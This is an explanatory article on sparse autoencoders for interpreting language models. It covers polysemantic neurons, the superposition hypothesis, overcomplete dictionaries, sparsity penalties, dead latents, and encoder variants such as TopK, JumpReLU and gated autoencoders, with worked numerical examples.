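# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: overcomplete, sparse, non-negative codes and the specificity of latents

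## Hidden states, neurons and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on small open models, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained them on a one-layer model of their own. Both groups objected that too many neurons, the units a network already has, respond to several unrelated things.

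### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step until the model can predict the next token from it. The vector for one token at one layer is the hidden state. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied.

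Most language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. An attention block copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part reads the token's vector through a linear map (a grid of weights that stretches, turns and mixes vectors) and adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. This running sum is called the residual stream.

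A dot product can measure how much of something a hidden state contains. To compute it, one multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. When one of the vectors is a direction, meaning a vector of length one, the dot product measures how far the other vector points along it. For example, the vector (3, 4) gives 3 along (1, 0). It gives 5 along (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction it points in, and 0 along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. Directions at right angles are called orthogonal, and moving a vector along one of them doesn't change its dot product with the other.

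Each neuron of an MLP computes one such dot product, between the hidden state and the neuron's own weights, and adds a constant called the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero, though some newer models use smoother functions instead. The whole MLP computes W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector it reads. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector ReLU(W₁h + b₁), which W₂ maps back to the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP typically has four neurons per residual dimension. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small open model from Google.

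An autoencoder can work on neuron activations or on the residual stream, and both count as hidden states. Bricken and colleagues used the 512 neuron activations per token from their model's only MLP, while Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream.

### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons fire almost exclusively for one property of the text, but others respond to several unrelated ones. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Seeing this neuron fire reveals little about the text, since the token could come from a footnote or from a conversation in a novel. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic.

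The pattern of single neurons responding to unrelated things is older than language models. Inception v1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to 2016 work on "multifaceted" neurons, and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing in brains mixed selectivity.

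Polysemanticity can also make a feature such as Arabic script nearly invisible to anyone who reads a model neuron by neuron. Bricken and colleagues searched for Arabic script in the twenty examples that most strongly activated each neuron in their model. Only one neuron had any, with one Arabic example among its twenty; eighteen of the others were English. The neuron whose activity best matched the autoencoder's Arabic unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. They consider this arrangement sensible for the model, because a token is hardly ever in two languages at once.

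Some apparent polysemanticity may be an artefact of measurement. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs which seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts often share a word form. A neuron that fires on both a river "bank" and a high-street "bank" may be responding only to the word. Accounting for this would lower the count of polysemantic neurons, but it does not explain the neuron above, since citations and Korean sentences have no words in common.

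### Coordinates of the residual stream

There is some reason to expect an MLP neuron to mean something, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and so distinguishes the coordinate axes from all other directions. Such axes are called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation. Every part of the network reads it and writes to it through linear maps, so rotating the whole space and applying the opposite rotation to all the maps would produce a model that computes the same function with different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, so careful writers do not call it a neuron.

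Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied this rotation to a model with 200 million parameters, after slightly changing its normalisation step to make the argument exact. The test loss, initially about 3.02, hardly changed. They had started from the observation that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears in a small model trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. The theory still seems right, except that ordinary training makes the axes slightly different from other directions.

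A comparison between an autoencoder and "the neurons" depends on whether the "neurons" are MLP neurons or residual coordinates, since residual coordinates are much easier to outperform. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets made of coordinates of the MLP's output, which like the residual stream has no privileged basis, had to be about a hundred times larger than sets of MLP neurons. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, about 200 neurons were enough, which is similar to the number of autoencoder units needed. This is evidence against the common belief that neurons are useless as units of analysis, but it covers only one grammatical task and doesn't rule out polysemanticity, since a neuron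 that contributes to verb agreement can also fire on Korean text.

### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the most influential explanation of why a network would mix its meanings in this way, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from features, the properties of the input that a model represents, and acknowledge that the word is hard to define. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, but counting only properties that humans understand is too narrow, because a model might find a useful chemical structure that no human has noticed. They settle on defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is a little circular.

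They next assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the hidden state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. If these directions are orthogonal and have length one, the dot product of the hidden state with W₁ recovers x₁. A space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks exploit this to represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the directions can stay orthogonal only until the represented features outnumber the dimensions.

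When feature directions overlap, an active feature also produces nonzero readings along neighbouring directions, as if those features were faintly present too. This effect is called interference. It is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that any given feature is absent nearly all the time. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most are not part of a clause about music.

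Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks with artificial features. The network squeezes a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For the version without the ReLU the loss has roughly this form:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. On balance, a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU changes this balance. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removes that too.

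In the best-known run, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

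In the pentagon, superposition recovers a feature that is active alone but can fail when two are active together. If every direction has length one, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs have one of −0.81. When a single feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU reduces the other four readings to zero and leaves the active feature at 0.69, so it is still clearly identifiable. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum points along the direction of the inactive feature between them. That feature reads 0.62, while the two active ones read 0.19 each, so only the false reading remains after the bias and the ReLU. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. If the five features occur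 independently, two or more are active on about 26 per cent of inputs when each is absent 80 per cent of the time, and on about 8 per cent when each is absent 90 per cent of the time.

If real models use superposition to represent more features than they have neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says it is very unclear how far its results carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

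### Polysemanticity without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of it. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models under such strong pressure towards sparsity that, at the extreme, only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out overlapping combinations of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

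Their explanation uses a single neuron that either fires or does not. Suppose that every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that each feature is followed by a different token. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, so guessing uniformly among k equally likely tokens gives a loss of ln k.

- If the neuron fires on A alone, the model is certain in a quarter of the cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest. The average cost is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.
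- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model guesses between two tokens whether the neuron fires or not. The cost is ln 2, about 0.69.

The lower loss goes to the neuron that responds to two things. Nothing here is in superposition, at least on the definition in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which requires overlapping directions together with a decoder that can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. The neuron's output is identical for A and for B, so no decoder could tell them apart. An autoencoder is in the same position: it can separate only what the hidden state still keeps separate. (Bricken and colleagues train theirs on squared error, which need not reward the same kind of merging.)

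Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues observe that if orthogonal feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though the directions remain orthogonal. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for all the features. They add that methods such as the sparse autoencoder can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so the method's success does not prove the superposition hypothesis either.

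Bricken and colleagues use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the autoencoder finds. Cunningham and colleagues also use the word for both, but distinguish "network features" from "dictionary features". Whether the autoencoder's features match the model's is an empirical question, and the shared name can suggest that they do before anyone has checked. It is safer to reserve "feature" for a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, and to call one hidden unit of the autoencoder, with its coefficient on a given token, a "latent".

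A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the directions from which a model builds its hidden states, without needing a list of the model's features in advance. If it works, each latent responds to one feature, and a person can describe a hidden state by naming the few latents active in it.

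## Overcomplete dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder reads a hidden state and computes one coefficient for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that coefficient and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the hidden state x, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of latent i and fᵢ is its coefficient. The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, which is the same for every token, while the coefficients vary.

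The expansion ratio, R, is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions of the hidden state. A dictionary with R above 1 is overcomplete. Cunningham and colleagues used an R of 2 in their main comparison, which for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M means a dictionary of 1,024 directions.

Many papers loosely call such a dictionary an "overcomplete basis". If the dictionary spans the space, every vector has infinitely many sets of coefficients, rather than the single set that a strict basis would give it.

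### One vector with many codes

The smallest example has three directions of length one in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

- g₁ = (1, 0)
- g₂ = (−1/2, 0.866)
- g₃ = (−1/2, −0.866)

These three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three to any sum leaves the sum unchanged. Take x = g₁ + g₂, which is the point (1/2, 0.866). For every number t, it is also true that

x = (1 + t)g₁ + (1 + t)g₂ + t g₃

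The coefficients are 1, 1 and 0 when t = 0; 2, 2 and 1 when t = 1; and 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 when t = −1/2. All three codes reconstruct x perfectly, so reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer one over another. But they would lead to different interpretations of x, because the coefficient of g₃ is zero in the first, positive in the second and negative in the third.

The ambiguity grows with the number of directions in the dictionary. If m directions span n dimensions, the codes for a given vector have m − n free parameters. The example above has one free parameter, and a dictionary of 4,096 directions spanning 512 dimensions has 3,584.

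Overcompleteness alone therefore does not explain a hidden state. An autoencoder with R = 2 could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly without learning anything, by using one latent to copy each coordinate when it is positive and another to copy its absolute value when it is negative. These latents would be no easier to interpret than the coordinates themselves. Choosing among the possible codes requires a further criterion, usually a preference for codes with few nonzero coefficients. The copying autoencoder does badly on this criterion because about half of its latents are active on every token.

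### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

The superposition hypothesis requires far more nearly orthogonal directions than dimensions. This is easy to achieve in a space of several hundred dimensions, although it is impossible in the plane.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If two unit vectors are drawn at random in n dimensions and the space is rotated so that one lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/n on average. The dot product therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. This is 0.71 in the plane, where two random directions usually overlap a great deal, and about 0.044 in 512 dimensions.

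In 512 dimensions, only about one pair of random unit vectors in 200,000 has a dot product above 0.2 or below −0.2. A dictionary of 4,096 random directions contains 8.4 million pairs, so about forty would overlap that much. In n dimensions, the chance that a dot product exceeds a fixed size ε falls roughly like exp(−nε²/2), which is why the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n.

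These small overlaps add up when many directions are active at once. If k random directions in n dimensions are active at strength 1, their combined interference along some other direction has a standard deviation of √(k/n). With 20 active directions in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.2, well below the reading of 1 that a feature would give if it were present. With 512 active directions it is 1, so interference and a real feature cannot be reliably told apart. A large dictionary is therefore only useful if few of its directions are active at a time.

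Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar meanings in a trained dictionary have directions at small angles to each other, so the directions are not spread at random. For example, three of their latents respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and all three point in similar directions.

Two older methods for finding directions in data cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It must stop after n directions because an n-dimensional space can contain at most n directions at right angles to one another. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's distribution is as far as possible from a bell curve. These directions need not be at right angles, but the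 standard version also finds at most n. Both methods give each vector a single code, so they avoid the ambiguity of the three-direction example, but they cannot give every feature its own direction if a model has more features than dimensions. For the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, either method would return at most two directions.

### From visual cortex to transformers

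Overcomplete dictionaries came to language models from neuroscience. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) wrote about the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, each of which responds to a pattern at a particular place, orientation and scale. Their earlier work had shown that searching for sparse codes of natural images produces similar patterns. In the 1997 paper they focused particularly on codes with more elements than the "effective dimensionality" of the input, which can be lower than its number of dimensions because data may fill only part of the space.

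Olshausen and Field also noticed that overlapping elements change how a single unit responds. Because the code is sparse, a unit that partly matches the image may stay inactive when another unit matches it better. Its response is therefore not just a dot product with the image. They suggested that this might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied the same method to word vectors, which represent each word by one list of numbers regardless of context. They turned dense vectors into longer ones in which more than 90 per cent of the entries were zero. For vectors with 300 numbers, they tried expansion ratios from 1 to 20. Average performance on tasks such as sentiment classification rose up to a ratio of 10 and then gradually declined.

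They also tested whether the new coordinates were easier to understand. Judges saw five words, four that ranked highest on one coordinate and one that ranked low on it, and had to find the intruder. In the group "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges were right 57 per cent of the time for the original coordinates and 71 per cent for the sparse ones, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is an early sign that such codes are more interpretable, but the experiment changed the length and the sparsity of the vectors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

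A word with several senses poses much the same problem as a polysemantic neuron, because one vector has to represent all the senses. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) separates them with sparse coding, which builds each word vector from a few shared directions called atoms of discourse. The clothing sense of "tie" should share atoms with words such as "jacket". The experiments suggested that a typical place in a text combines only three or four atoms.

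Yun, Chen, Olshausen et al. (2021) applied the method to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a single dictionary, with non-negative coefficients, for all twelve layers of BERT, an early transformer from Google whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. One direction came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the input to the network, the examples with the largest coefficients for this direction mixed several senses of "left", but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb.

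They checked this result on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which linguists have labelled every word's part of speech. A classifier that used only this one coefficient at layer 4 identified when "left" was a verb with 97.2 per cent precision and 95.8 per cent recall. A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech did about as well. The test included only sentences containing "left", so it could not show whether the direction also responded to unrelated words.

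Yun and colleagues searched iteratively for the best coefficients for each hidden state, running 1,000 steps to be safe. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it could handle the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to train on. They also worried that an iterative search might be too powerful and recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is.

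### Choosing the expansion ratio

No one knows how many features a language model has, so there is no obvious value for the ratio R. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their model's 512 neurons, giving ratios from 1 to 256, and focused on a dictionary with a ratio of 8. They kept finding rarer latents as the dictionaries grew, which they took as a sign that even the largest had not captured all the features of a one-layer model. They argue that the exact size matters less than one might expect, because a small dictionary should represent roughly the same features with broader latents. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones, although they reconstructed the hidden states less accurately.

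Later dictionaries have many more latents, but how overcomplete a dictionary is also depends on the number of dimensions in the model's hidden states. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with about 33,000 and 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. The larger size equals that of Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, but the ratio of latents to dimensions is 32 instead of 256, because Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. *Llama Scope* also lists dictionaries of up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. The largest in its comparison has 34 million latents and was trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Outsiders don't know its expansion ratio because Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the model.

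At this scale, the computing budget largely determines the dictionary's size. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a larger dictionary can be trained for fewer steps on the same budget. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders to find the combination of latents and steps with the lowest loss for each budget, then extrapolated from the results. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps. But their loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on the coefficients, and they describe it as an imperfect proxy for interpretability. The procedure finds an efficient size for a given budget, which may be far from the number of features in the model.

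### Dead latents

A dictionary can contain more directions than it uses. A dead latent never, or almost never, fires on a large sample of text, so its direction contributes little or nothing to reconstructions. Dead latents rarely recover without intervention. If the input to a latent's ReLU is negative on every token, small changes to the latent's weights do not affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent does not update them.

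Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35 per cent in the one with 4 million and 65 per cent in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live latents, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times as large. Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely, since a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not fire in such a sample.

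With enough dead latents, a dictionary no longer has more active directions than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained autoencoders on MLP neurons instead of the residual stream. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons (R = 2) might have fewer than half its latents active enough to score. It would then have fewer active latents than neurons, giving an effective expansion ratio below 1. More latents stayed active when the encoder and decoder had separate weights instead of the shared weights of the team's standard design.

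At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents, those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, by pointing each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This lowered the loss and produced more latents that seemed interpretable. Another group remained that fired on only about one token in 10 million, and they could interpret almost none of these latents.

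The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired together. Counting dead latents would not have revealed that nearly all of them detected the same thing.

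A large dictionary can have few dead latents. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues report that dead latents were rarely an issue in their 256 autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active on each token during training. They start with a high limit and lower it over the first tenth of training, which spreads activity more evenly across the latents. But their largest dictionaries are about 250 times smaller than the one in which Templeton and colleagues found 65 per cent of latents dead, so the same schedule may not work at that size.

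## Sparse codes in which few latents are active

The L0 of a code is its number of nonzero coefficients, which for an autoencoder is the number of latents active on a token. Papers usually report the average L0 over many tokens. An overcomplete dictionary gives every hidden state infinitely many codes, but often only one has the lowest L0.

In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees in the plane, the vector 2g₁ has the codes (2 + t, t, t) for every number t. One coefficient is nonzero when t = 0, two are when t = −2, and all three are for any other t. Choosing the lowest L0 therefore gives (2, 0, 0), the code that uses only g₁. For g₁ + g₂, the same rule gives the less desirable code (0, 0, −1), because this vector also equals −g₃ and that code has one nonzero coefficient, while (1, 1, 0) has two. If coefficients can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, the code with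 the lowest L0 is (1, 1, 0), which uses g₁ and g₂.

### When the sparsest code is unique

Suppose two codes, each with at most k active latents, produce the same vector. Subtracting one code from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k dictionary directions that equals zero. If no 2k directions in the dictionary can cancel like this, the two codes must be identical. In the plane, two directions cancel only if they lie on the same line, so if no two do, a vector has at most one code with a single active latent. Any three directions in the plane can cancel, so a vector may have several codes with two active latents.

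Checking every set of directions in a large dictionary is impractical, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a theorem by Donoho and Elad that requires comparing only pairs. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two directions of length one. If a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents, it is sparser than every other code for the same vector. For the three directions in the plane, μ is 1/2, so the limit is 1.5 and the theorem covers only codes with one active latent. Even if μ is 0.2, the limit is 3 and the theorem covers codes with at most two active latents.

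This guarantee covers the worst case. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a less strict condition for dictionaries in which any small group of directions is close to orthogonal. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) state in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that K active features out of N can be recovered from M dimensions with high probability if M exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). With 20 active features out of 4,096, K log(N/K) is about 106, well below the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, although the number of dimensions required also depends on the constant. That number grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

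The sparsest code can be hard to find even when it is unique. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the dictionary grows. Trying every set of 20 latents out of 4,096 would take about 7 × 10⁵³ attempts.

The usual workaround is to replace L0 with the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. An L1 penalty pushes a coefficient towards zero equally hard however small it gets, so small coefficients keep shrinking until they reach zero. With a penalty on squared coefficients, the push weakens as they shrink, which tends to leave many small nonzero ones. Minimising L1 gives the same code as minimising L0 if the active features are few enough and their directions different enough.

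### The autoencoder and its loss

Cunningham and colleagues define their autoencoder with three equations:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The coefficients are c₁ to cₘ, and the dictionary directions f₁ to fₘ are the rows of the matrix M. Like an MLP neuron, each latent computes its coefficient from a bias and a dot product with the hidden state. A negative bias acts as a threshold.

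The loss has two terms. The first, ‖x − x̂‖², measures accuracy as the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second is an L1 term that encourages sparsity, and it equals the sum of the coefficients because none of them is negative. α sets the weight of the L1 term relative to the squared error. At α = 0 the loss does not favour sparse codes, and if α is large enough the best code has no active latents.

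Each row of M has length one. Otherwise, training could double the length of every direction and halve every coefficient, which would halve the L1 term without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this could shrink the penalty towards zero without any latent switching off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 study of GPT-2 and GPT-4, instead lets the lengths vary in its L1 baselines on GPT-4 but includes them in the penalty.

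The encoder and decoder both use M, so their weights are tied. Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons for tying them: the direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the direction that represents it, tying halves the memory needed, and it leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret.

Separate encoder and decoder weights help when dictionary directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). With tied weights, a hidden state equal to f₂ activates latent 1 at 0.6, even though f₁ is absent. A bias of −0.6 removes this false activation but also lowers the correct activation for f₁ from 1 to 0.4. A separate encoder can instead use the direction (1, −0.75) for latent 1, which gives 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂.

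Training the autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers run the language model, with its weights fixed, over a large body of text and collect the hidden states at one layer. O'Neill and colleagues used 406 million tokens for GPT-2 Small. At each step, the autoencoder encodes and reconstructs a batch of hidden states, and an optimiser, usually Adam, adjusts the autoencoder's weights and biases to lower the average loss.

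Most of the difficulty lies in the encoder. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out that once the codes are fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Their method, which alternates between training the encoder and solving for the decoder, outperformed standard training when data were scarce.

### One pass instead of a search

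Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder performs one round of a classical sparse coding method, with weights learned in training. The classical method starts with every coefficient at zero, then repeatedly changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error and applies a rule that makes it sparser.

A single round may not be enough to find the correct code. Suppose the three directions in the plane form a dictionary with tied weights and no bias. For the hidden state g₁, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). For g₁ + g₂, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the code is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The right latents are active, but at half the right strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but make the first one wrong.

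This shortfall is an example of the amortisation gap, the difference between the codes that an encoder produces and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. Amortising here means doing the computationally heavy work once, during training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every input.

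O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot always give every latent its correct value when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. Before the ReLU, a latent's reading for two features together is the sum of its readings for each alone. For latent 1 to be correct both when feature 1 is active alone and when feature 2 is also active, feature 2 must add zero to latent 1's reading. The same is true of every pair, so each of the N latents would need a reading that no other feature changes. This requires N linearly independent readings, but a hidden state with M dimensions can supply only M.

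The proof concerns exact recovery of every possible code, but an encoder can still do well on typical codes. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019) showed this for non-negative codes and tied weights in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*. The encoder activates the right latents with high probability if few features are active, the feature directions are nearly orthogonal, the biases are suitably negative and the weights start close to the true directions. Gradient descent then moves the weights to within a small distance of the true directions. Nguyen and colleagues call their limit on the number of active features rather restrictive. The need to start close to the true directions is a further restriction, since nobody knows a language model's true directions in advance.

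O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When the methods learned both the dictionary and the codes, classical sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the autoencoder. When the researchers supplied the correct codes and trained only the encoder, a multi-layer perceptron scored about 0.1 higher than the autoencoder's usual encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

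O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on 768-dimensional hidden states from GPT-2 Small. They then asked GPT-4o to explain 500 latents from each and to predict from the explanations which examples would activate them. The latents with a perceptron encoder had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding. The more powerful encoder therefore produced more interpretable latents on this test. This is evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong encoder would find features the model can't use, but it isn't conclusive, because a latent can be easy to describe without the model using it. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low score to a badly tuned implementation and don't explain the perceptron's advantage.

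### L1 shrinkage

The L1 penalty also has a side effect on the latents that stay active. Suppose a hidden state consists of one dictionary direction at strength a, and only the matching latent is active, with coefficient c. The loss is then

(a − c)² + αc

Its slope with respect to c is −2(a − c) + α, which is zero when

c = a − α/2

If a is below α/2, the best coefficient is zero. The penalty switches off weak latents, as intended, but it also subtracts α/2 from the coefficients of all the others. This shrinkage makes the reconstruction shorter than the input, even with a perfect dictionary. With α = 1, a true strength of 2 becomes 1.5 and a true strength of 10 becomes 9.5, so the weaker feature loses 25 per cent and the stronger one 5 per cent.

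*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes the problem to training on L1 when the goal is the most accurate reconstruction at a given L0. An autoencoder can lower its L1 by shrinking coefficients without making any of them zero. Several newer designs determine which latents are active separately from the size of their coefficients.

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so the loss needs no sparsity term. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) explains that, as a result, no penalty shrinks the remaining activations.

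TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether simple or complicated. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token, by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 and the other with 2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.2 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only the 2 for the second. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

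JumpReLU gives a latent a threshold τ. A reading above τ passes through unchanged, and any other reading becomes zero. With τ = 0.5, a reading of 2 stays at 2, whereas an ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would reduce it to 1.5. Zhu and colleagues describe JumpReLU as hard thresholding and the ordinary ReLU as soft thresholding. They show that soft thresholding follows from an L1 penalty, and that JumpReLU and TopK both follow from limiting L0 directly.

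A gated autoencoder computes two readings for each latent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the coefficients as

c = 1[π > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag), with π = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

Here b_d is the decoder's constant vector. The gate π determines whether the latent is active, and the other reading determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the reconstruction error alone could not train the gate. The loss therefore also includes the error of a second reconstruction that uses the gate readings as coefficients. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken coefficients do not distort the dictionary.

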